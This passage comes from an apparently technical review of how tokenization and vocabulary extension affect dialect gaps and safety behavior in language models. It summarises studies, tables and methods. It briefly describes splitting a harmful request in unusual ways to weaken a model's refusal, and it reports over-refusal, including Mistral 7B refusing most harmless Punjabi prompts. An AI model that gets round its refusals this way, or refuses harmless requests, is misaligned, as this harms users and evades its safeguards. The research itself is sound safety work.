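Retraining models with different tokenizers comes closer to measuring a tokenizer's full effect. Wegmann and colleagues trained one BERT model for each tokenizer on the same 750 million tokens of mixed text. They tested the models on four tasks: judging sentiment, recognizing paraphrases, deciding whether one text supports another, and deciding whether one text answers another. They repeated the tasks after converting the text to a randomly chosen dialect (Appalachian, Chicano, Indian, Singaporean or African American English), and again after adding typing and spelling errors.

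The table shows the average score on the original tasks and how many points each model lost after each change.

| Vocabulary size | Original score | Loss from dialect | Loss from misspelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 78.5 | 1.9 | 6.9 |
| 4,000 | 80.1 | 1.9 | 10.3 |
| 32,000 | 81.7 | 2.0 | 13.3 |
| 64,000 | 81.2 | 1.8 | 12.9 |
| 128,000 | 81.4 | 1.8 | 14.0 |

A vocabulary of 500 tokens splits nearly every word in any dialect, while one of 128,000 keeps most SAE words whole. If splitting causes the dialect gap, the larger vocabulary should help SAE most and widen the gap, but the gap stayed at about 2 points across the whole range.

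The result was very different for misspellings, where the smallest vocabulary lost half as much as the largest. This is probably because a small vocabulary splits words into small pieces, and a misspelling changes only the piece with the error. With a large vocabulary, an error turns a familiar whole word into unfamiliar fragments.

This contrast limits what we can conclude from the dialect result, because the conversion rules mostly change grammar and rarely produce the respellings that a tokenizer would break up. Results from a test with "doin" and "dat" might be closer to those in the last column. The loss would probably be smaller than for random errors, since dialect spellings recur and a model can learn them, but the experiment didn't measure this.

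The text used to build the vocabulary made little difference either. The loss from dialect was 1.4 points with a vocabulary from Wikipedia, 2.2 with biomedical abstracts and 2.4 with Twitter. Twitter has the most informal spelling of the three, so better coverage of such spellings did not narrow the gap here. With one model per tokenizer, differences this small could easily be due to chance. Only removing the pre-splitting rule had a large effect. It raised the loss from dialect to 3.6 points but also cut the original score to 73.4, so the damage was not specific to dialect.

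Wegmann and colleagues also trained the models to identify which variety of English a text was in. Every model with a pre-splitting rule and a vocabulary of at least 4,000 tokens had an F1 between 88.0 and 88.9 out of 100. Changing the tokenizer would therefore probably not stop a toxicity classifier from detecting dialect.

### Fourteen otherwise identical models

Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of experiment in *TokSuite*, with larger models and existing tokenizers. They trained 14 language models of about a billion parameters each, with the same architecture, starting values and sources of training text. Tokens shared by several vocabularies started with the same internal representation. The tokenizers ranged from one with 259 entries, which reads single bytes, to several with about 256,000.

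The training text was in English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. The test started from 40 simple multiple-choice questions, such as the capital of France, in each of the five languages. Native speakers then rewrote the questions in regional dialects, informal language and other variants. The researchers measured how much of its original accuracy each model lost:

relative drop = (original accuracy − accuracy after the change) ÷ original accuracy

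A model that falls from 80% to 68% has a drop of 0.15.

| Variety | Average drop | Range across 14 tokenizers | Byte-level model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farsi dialects | 0.30 | 0.22 to 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Turkish dialects | 0.15 | 0.04 to 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Italian dialects | 0.12 | −0.02 to 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Colloquial English | 0.16 | 0.10 to 0.24 | 0.15 |

The byte-level model has no whole-word tokens in any dialect, so its tokenizer cannot favor the standard variety in the usual way. It still lost about as much accuracy as the average model. This is some of the best evidence that a dialect gap can arise without subword tokenization.

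Given these ranges, the tokenizer could matter, especially in Turkish. But no tokenizer did well everywhere. Mistral's Tekken had the smallest drop for Italian dialects and the largest for Farsi ones. With so few questions, chance also affects the results. Altıntaş and colleagues trained three models that shared a tokenizer and differed only in their random starting values, and the drop from adding accent marks still varied from 0.44 to 0.56.

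Fertility did not predict which models coped best. TokenMonster, a tokenizer built only from English, used 7.74 tokens per Farsi word, while the multilingual XGLM tokenizer used 1.36. TokenMonster still had a smaller drop in accuracy on Farsi dialects (0.22 compared with 0.30). Its original accuracy in Farsi was lower, so it had less room to fall, but its fertility was almost six times as high. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that TokenMonster benefits from splitting the same word more consistently, for example whether or not a space comes before it.

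They conclude that the tokenizer matters more for robustness than the size of the model or the length of its training. Their main evidence is that models with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and the same tokenizer had average drops of 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22 across all the changes they tested. This conclusion seems too strong. Their 1-billion-parameter model with Qwen 3's tokenizer had an average drop of 0.26, but the original Qwen3 8B, which has the same tokenizer and far more training, had a drop of 0.11. That gap is larger than the one between the best and worst of the 14 tokenizers (0.17 and 0.27). The two Qwen models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison cannot show which of these differences helped, but it does show that robustness can improve a lot with the same tokenizer.

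Every model trained on about 100 billion tokens, so those with longer tokens saw more text, from 100 gigabytes for the byte-level model to 477 for XGLM. This difference could have distorted the results, but the average drop hardly changed when the researchers retrained four of the models on identical text. None of the 14 models had any safety tuning, so the study cannot show how their tokenizers would affect refusals.

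### Unknown words and fragmented words

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) does measure refusals in Indian and other South Asian languages, but it tests tokenization only indirectly. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri had native speakers translate 500 prompts into 12 languages and gave them to ten models. GPT-4o then labeled each response as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal. A model's responses to the same prompt received the same label in all the languages for only 12.8% of prompts. Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of the harmless prompts in Punjabi, the highest rate in the study.

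To check whether tokenizers caused these differences, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri ran 5,000 of the prompts through two multilingual tokenizers and counted unknown tokens, which are placeholders that some tokenizers use for text they cannot represent. They found none in any language and concluded that poor coverage of the scripts is unlikely to explain why safety behavior varies.

That rules out lost text, but a word can break into ten pieces without producing any unknown tokens. In *TokSuite*, for example, the byte-level tokenizer uses 7.72 tokens per Farsi word. Most current tokenizers can fall back on bytes, so they would pass this check however finely they split the text. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri acknowledge that their two tokenizers still differ in how finely they split words.

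The check also used the wrong tokenizers, those of IndicBERT and XLM-R, which are not among the ten models in the study. IndicBERT's tokenizer, made for Indian languages, averaged 1.325 tokens per word, and XLM-R's averaged 1.469. These low figures may not hold for GPT-4o mini, Llama or Mistral. A better check would count tokens per word with each model's own tokenizer, where the developer has published it, and compare those counts with the refusal rates. It would also have to account for how much text in each language each model was trained on.

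The refusal rates are also hard to interpret. The instructions to GPT-4o put an appropriate refusal under "safe" and a clear refusal under "refusal", so the same response could get either label. And because the study compares languages, even a perfect analysis of its tokenizers would not show whether tokenizers cause differences in safety behavior between dialects of English.

### The missing experiment

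Evidence that splitting can change refusals is compatible with evidence that it does not explain the dialect gap, because the two concern different kinds of splits. A refusal can fail when a model receives token sequences that it almost never saw in training. An AAE prompt is normally split in a way the model has seen in training, though perhaps not often. When researchers varied how finely a tokenizer splits such text, the gap in reasoning did not shrink consistently, and the gap in language tasks barely changed. Ordinary splitting is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the reasoning gap. Unusual spellings are the most likely exception, because vocabulary size strongly affected the results for misspelled text.

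No one has yet combined these methods with a count of refusals. The experiment would need harmless and harmful requests written by AAE speakers, each paired with an SAE version that means the same thing. Researchers would give both versions to a current chatbot, splitting the text into tokens in the ordinary way and in several alternative ways. They would count explicit and soft refusals and calculate how much the gap between AAE and SAE changes with the split. Comparing requests that have dialect spellings with those that have only dialect grammar would show whether the tokenizer's effect comes from the spellings.

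Such a study would need about 3,700 requests in each dialect to detect a 2-point change in the gap 80% of the time, assuming that all the refusal rates are around 5% and every response is independent. Using the same requests under every split should reduce that number. By comparison, Kondapally and colleagues set aside 173 pairs of tweets for testing.

A training experiment would cost more but could start from existing models. Researchers could give the 14 *TokSuite* models identical safety tuning, add a model whose vocabulary comes partly from AAE text, and compare refusals in SAE and AAE. If the added model had the same training text and tuning as the others but a smaller dialect gap, the tokenizer would be the likely reason.

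## Adding vocabulary, and what it does to safety behavior

Building a fairer tokenizer from scratch requires training a new model to use it. Vocabulary extension requires less training, because a developer adds tokens to a finished model and then trains it to use them. This can greatly reduce token counts in languages that the original tokenizer covers badly, but the extra training can also change the model's behavior, including what it refuses. Most published extensions are for languages other than English, and a few are for medicine or law.

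### How extension works

Yamaguchi and colleagues extended chat models to seven languages. They began each extension with a standard procedure:

1. They built a second tokenizer, with 50,000 tokens, from text in the new language.
2. From this tokenizer, they took the most frequent tokens that the model lacked, 10,000 by default.
3. They enlarged two of the model's tables to make room for the new tokens. The input table turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The output table helps the model score each token as a candidate for the next one.
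4. They started each new token at the average of its old pieces, in both tables.
5. They continued training the model to predict the next token, using 500 million tokens of ordinary text in the language.

In the last step, they trained only the two tables and the model's top two and bottom two layers. *Vocabulary Customization for Efficient Domain-Specific LLM Deployment* (2025), which extends a model for online shopping, trains every parameter instead.

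To see how the averaging works, suppose a developer adds "buildin'" as a token and the old pieces are "build", "in" and an apostrophe. If embeddings had only two numbers and those of the pieces were (0.2, 0.9), (0.4, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.5), the new token would start at

((0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6) ÷ 3, (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.5) ÷ 3) = (0.4, 0.5)

Real embeddings are much longer. Those in Llama 3 8B have 4,096 numbers each, and *Learning Faster with Better Tokens* (Balde, Roy and colleagues, 2026) estimates that adding 10,000 tokens to the model creates about 80 million new parameters.

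The average is a rough starting point. It ignores the order of the pieces and gives the apostrophe as much weight as "build". It also makes the model unlikely to write the new token. A token's score depends linearly on its row in the output table, so "buildin'" starts with the average of its pieces' scores. If the model is about to write "build" and scores the three pieces 9, 0 and 0, the new token scores 3. Probabilities grow exponentially with these scores, so "build" would be e<sup>6</sup>, or about 400, times as likely as "buildin'". Continued training has to correct this.

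Some new tokens may never appear. BPE applies its merges in a fixed order, and an extension normally puts the new merges after the old ones. In the toy tokenizer that learned "doing" but not "doin", the old merges turn "doin" into "d" and "oin". If the second tokenizer built "doin" by merging "do" with "in", adding that merge at the end has no effect, because "in" is already part of "oin".

Purason, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words*, measured this problem in 70 languages. When they took new tokens from a second tokenizer, merges could not produce 4% to 10% of them, depending on the model and the number of tokens added. They solved this by continuing to train the original tokenizer. They split the new text with the existing merges, counted the remaining pairs, and added merges based on those counts. This left no unreachable tokens and, with 32,000 tokens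 added to Qwen2.5's vocabulary, compressed text 9.6% better on average.

### Why extension could disturb safety tuning

Safety tuning happened before the new tokens existed. Suppose a model learned to refuse a harmful request containing a slang word that the tokenizer split into three pieces. After the word gets its own token, the same request contains a token that was in none of the safety examples. Wolf and colleagues found that splitting a harmful request in an unusual way can weaken a model's internal refusal signal, so a new token plausibly could too. The model could also refuse a harmless request if it no longer resembles the ones the model learned to answer.

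Continued training is a second risk, even when no tokens are added. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) argues that models learn refusal as a narrow special case, which is easy to learn and to overwrite. As evidence, it reports that a model's responses to harmful instructions resemble one another much more than its responses to ordinary instructions do.

In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) measured how much safety a model can lose when developers adapt it to several professions. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat, now an old model, on 5,000 examples each from medicine, law and programming, in that order, without changing its vocabulary. Their safety score averages the model's refusal rate on harmful prompts, its truthfulness and its lack of social bias.

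| Version of Llama 2 7B Chat | Safety score | Score on professional tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| Fine-tuning with 10% safety examples | 64.8 | 60.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 |

SafeAnchor estimates which directions of change in the model's parameters matter most for safety, then largely removes those directions from each training update. This preserved most of the original safety score but lowered the score on the professional tasks by 1.3 points. The safety score does not include false refusals, so it cannot be used to tell whether the model also became more willing to answer harmless questions.

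Extension usually uses raw text, such as web pages, which differs even more from the conversations used in safety tuning. Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, explain that raw text lacks the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's. They trained OLMo 2 7B on raw text in five languages. Updating the whole model reduced its English chat and instruction-following scores by 34.1% on average. Freezing the half of its weights that mattered most for English limited the loss to 5.9% and also gave the best results on a set of English safety tests.

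Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can change its safety behavior. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned six small chat models on 1,000 harmless questions and answers in English or one of eight other languages. Compliance with harmful requests then rose or fell, depending on the model and the language. These changes did not consistently follow changes in the models' general ability, so a developer could not rely on an ordinary accuracy test to reveal them.

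### Safety scores in seven languages

Yamaguchi and colleagues are among the few to have measured safety after adding vocabulary. They extended Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to each of seven languages separately (Amharic, Bengali, Burmese, Gujarati, Sinhala, Tamil and Telugu). They compared three methods, assuming that they had raw text in each language but no conversations.

Plain extension applies the standard procedure directly to the chat model.

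The chat-vector method, which Huang and colleagues proposed in 2024, starts from the base model, the version from before chat training. A developer extends the base model, then adds the difference between the original chat and base models:

new weight = extended base weight + (chat weight − base weight)

If a weight is 1.0 in the base model, 1.3 in the chat model and 0.8 in the extended base model, the method adds the 0.3 difference between the first two to 0.8, giving 1.1. The original models had no weights for the new tokens, so the difference cannot supply chat training for them. The method also requires a base model, which some developers do not release.

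ElChat, the method that Yamaguchi and colleagues propose, needs only the chat model. After plain extension, it blends the weights of the extended layers with those of the original layers, leaving out the embedding and output tables because the vocabularies no longer match. It then copies back the original embeddings and output weights of the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation. Without this copying step, the extended Llama 3.1 solved 37% of a set of English math problems instead of 58%.

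The researchers also trained versions on the same text without adding any tokens. The table gives average scores across the seven languages, in percent, where higher is better. The last column measures how well the model follows instructions in English.

| Model | Version | TruthfulQA | ToxiGen | ImplicitHate | English instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | Original | 36 | 9 | 9 | 70 |
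| Qwen2.5 | Continued training only | 53 | 14 | 14 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5 | Plain extension | 56 | 20 | 18 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5 | Chat vector | 56 | 22 | 20 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5 | ElChat | 56 | 16 | 15 | 54 |
| Llama 3.1 | Original | 36 | 9 | 9 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 | Continued training only | 46 | 14 | 15 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 | Plain extension | 22 | 20 | 19 | 34 |
| Llama 3.1 | Chat vector | 25 | 19 | 16 | 38 |
| Llama 3.1 | ElChat | 37 | 15 | 13 | 47 |

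Vocabulary extension improved most of the safety scores. The exceptions were on TruthfulQA, where Llama 3.1 lost 14 points with plain extension and 11 with the chat vector. ElChat was the only extension method that never did worse on average than the original model.

None of the three safety tests measures refusals. TruthfulQA checks whether a model picks true answers over common misconceptions. ToxiGen and ImplicitHate compare how likely the model is to produce benign and harmful sentences. A model could improve on all three and still start answering harmful requests or refusing harmless ones.

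The individual scores are also unstable. With continued training only, Llama 3.1's accuracy on TruthfulQA was 0% in Amharic and Tamil but 94% in Sinhala. Since 0% is worse than guessing, the model was probably following a pattern unrelated to the truth, such as always choosing the answer in the same position. The 11- and 14-point losses may be partly due to the same problem.

The gains on ToxiGen may be partly an artifact of tokenization. Yamaguchi and colleagues also extended Qwen3 14B, a newer model, to Amharic, Bengali and Telugu. Continued training left its average ToxiGen score at 11%, while plain extension on the same text raised it to 26%. The new tokens may have made the model less likely to produce harmful text. But they also changed how the tokenizer split the test sentences, and Sun and colleagues' slang comparison showed how much splitting can distort such probabilities.

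Continued training without new tokens lowered the English instruction-following scores of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 slightly more than plain extension did, so the raw text, rather than the new vocabulary, probably caused the damage. But Qwen3's score fell from 65% to 61% with continued training alone and to 55% with plain extension, so new tokens can add to the damage in some models.

### Using a model's own sense of words

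The standard procedure picks tokens by how often they occur. *Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) introduces FragMend, a method that instead looks for words and parts of words that the model already treats as units. It relies on the tendency of models to reassemble split words in their early layers. In one example from the paper, the tokenizer splits the name "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la", and the model has assembled "Lay" by the first layer and the whole name by the fifth.

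FragMend works as follows:

1. It runs a word through the model and saves the hidden state of each piece at every layer.
2. It inserts each hidden state into a prompt that makes the model repeat whatever the hidden state represents.
3. If the model writes the whole word, or a part made of several pieces, that string becomes a new token.
4. It converts the hidden state from the earliest layer where this succeeded into a starting embedding.
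5. It trains only the embeddings on a small amount of text.

An earlier method, Tokens2Words, adds only whole words. By including parts of words, FragMend found two to three times as many new tokens in 1,000 sequences of text.

Mehta and colleagues tested these methods on 14 languages, including English. Initial embeddings based on hidden states beat the usual alternatives by about 20 points in several languages with non-Latin scripts, but plain averaging worked best in languages with the Latin alphabet. Extending the vocabulary also did little to reduce token counts for Latin-alphabet languages, and those with little training data often lost accuracy. The tests covered topic classification, reading comprehension and word prediction, but not safety.

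FragMend can add a dialect word such as "doin'" only if the model already assembles it from its pieces, so the method leaves out the words that a new token would help most. The test in the first three steps could still be useful on its own, since it would show a researcher which dialect spellings a model recognizes as words and which it handles only as fragments.

### Medicine and law

Among published vocabulary extensions, those that add professional terms come closest to covering the language of a community within English. In *Evaluation of LLMs in Medical Text Summarization*, Balde, Roy and colleagues (2025) compared tokens per word in news articles and medical abstracts.

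| Tokenizer | News | Medical abstracts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 1.23 | 1.45 | 0.22 |
| Mistral | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 | 1.07 | 1.21 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2 | 1.28 | 1.46 | 0.18 |

These gaps are two to three times the 0.07 that Yang measured between AAE and SAE tweets. Llama 3.1 splits the medical term "cardiomyopathy" into four tokens despite its large vocabulary.

Balde and colleagues (2026) added up to 10,000 medical or legal tokens to the vocabularies of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. To keep the models small, they first replaced old tokens that the models had hardly seen in training or that the tokenizer could not produce. They compared the extended models with models that had the same extra training but no new tokens. For Llama 3.1, the new tokens lowered tokens per word from 1.16 to 1.05 on ordinary medical cases and from 1.03 to 1.01 on legal ones.

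The summaries improved less clearly. ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference summary, rose from 24.89 to 24.98 for Llama 3.1 on ordinary medical cases and fell from 25.68 to 24.23 for Qwen2.5 on legal ones. A language model acting as judge rated the medical summaries more coherent, relevant and faithful after vocabulary extension, but its ratings of the legal ones were mixed and covered only 20 samples. The clearest benefit was faster training, which took 6.5 to 8.5 hours instead of 10.5 to 12.5.

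Neither study measures refusals or any other safety behavior, and both use base models, which have no safety tuning for added vocabulary to weaken. The 2026 study includes a warning that its models are not ready for deployment without safety checks. No published study of adding medical, legal or slang vocabulary appears to report refusal rates before and after. So it is unknown whether giving a word like "fentanyl" its own token would make a medical chatbot more or less likely to answer a doctor's question about it.

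### The case for dialect and slang

The case for extending a tokenizer's vocabulary is much weaker for dialects of English than for a language like Amharic. Yamaguchi and colleagues extended the vocabularies of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, which made the models generate text two to six times as fast in the seven languages they tested. They left out languages that use the Latin alphabet because tokenizers split these into fewer pieces and extension usually helps them less. Closing the whole gap in token counts between AAE and SAE tweets would save about two tokens in a 30-word tweet.

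There is also little text to train on. At 20 tokens each, the 1.1 million tweets by likely AAE users in Blodgett and colleagues' collection would come to about 22 million tokens, about 4% of what Yamaguchi and colleagues used for each language. Web text is a poor substitute because so many of the pages that a dialect model labels as AAE are lists of names. Choosing new tokens by how often they appear in those pages might add rappers' names instead of dialect spellings.

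Filters designed for other purposes could also remove dialect words and texting spellings. Balde and colleagues kept only candidate tokens made entirely of letters, to avoid dates and formatting. The same rule would exclude "b4", "2day" and "y'all".

Slang is also hard to cover with new tokens because it changes quickly. A model needs text and training to learn a new token, and by the time a developer has collected enough examples, speakers may have moved on to another word. Spelling varies too, so "doin", "doin'" and "doinn" would each need a token. Wolf and colleagues' consistency training might handle this variation better. Adding tokens also doesn't help with slang such as "bear", which already has its own token.

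A dedicated token might make bias easier to learn. If a slang word occurs mostly in harmful training examples, a single token gives the model a simpler signal to associate with refusal than several pieces that also appear in other words. No one seems to have tested this. The added risk may be small, since Wegmann and colleagues' models could identify varieties of English about equally well with most tokenizers.

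For most dialects, further training with the existing vocabulary is a better first step than adding tokens. It fixed most of Llama Guard 3's difficulty with Singlish, leaving little for new tokens to improve. Medical terms are better candidates for new tokens because their spelling is stable, they split into more pieces, and they appear in plenty of text.

### Checks before and after extension

A developer who decides to extend a vocabulary should measure the model's behavior for each group of speakers first, because it is impossible to tell afterward whether the extension caused a gap or the model already had one. Four checks belong before the training starts:

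1. Count tokens per word in text that members of each group wrote, using the model's own tokenizer. If the gap is small, the extension is probably not worth the risk.
2. Collect harmful requests and similar harmless ones in each variety, preferably from its speakers. Record unsafe answers, explicit refusals and soft refusals. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, pairs prompts in this way because a model can look safe simply by refusing harmless requests.
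3. Split the text of every proposed token with the extended tokenizer. Purason and colleagues' test counts a token as unreachable if this does not return the token itself. Some tokenizers, including Llama 3's, can skip the merges when a whole word is in the vocabulary, so the developer should turn that feature off for the test and then check which tokens depend on it.
4. Ask speakers to read the list of proposed tokens. They can spot spam, names and slurs that a frequency count would let through.

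The developer should also train a control model on the same text without adding new tokens. Without a control, Yamaguchi and colleagues' results would have seemed to show that new vocabulary ruined the models' ability to follow instructions, when most of the loss came from training on the text.

After the extension, the developer should repeat the token counts and the requests for every group, including SAE speakers. Testing only in standard English can miss serious changes. When Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Yet versions of the model tuned in non-English languages generally complied with fewer harmful requests in English. A developer who extended a model for AAE and tested it only in SAE could likewise miss an increase in harmful compliance in AAE.

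If the developer added tokens without replacing any, the old pieces remain available, and the extended model can process each request twice, once with the new tokens and once with the old pieces. If it refuses one version and answers the other, the new tokens are affecting whether it refuses. This comparison needs the control model too, because the extended model has recently had less training on the old pieces.

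Small tests will miss small changes in the refusal rate. With 200 harmless requests per group and a refusal rate of about 5%, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. Detecting a rise from 5% to 7% would take about 2,200 requests before the vocabulary extension and another 2,200 after it, or fewer if the developer uses the same requests both times.

Any guard model in front of the chatbot has its own tokenizer, which the extension does not change. The guard model may still flag words that the chatbot now handles well, so the developer should test the complete system as well as the chatbot.

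If safety has declined for any group, more training can restore some of it. After each stage of adaptation, Guo and colleagues tested their model on 200 harmful prompts. If its refusal rate had fallen by more than 5% of the original rate, they trained it for another 200 steps on a mixture of professional and safety examples. The safety examples paired harmful prompts with refusals and harmless prompts with helpful answers. For a model with an extended vocabulary, both kinds of safety example should include the new tokens in the group's own variety of English.
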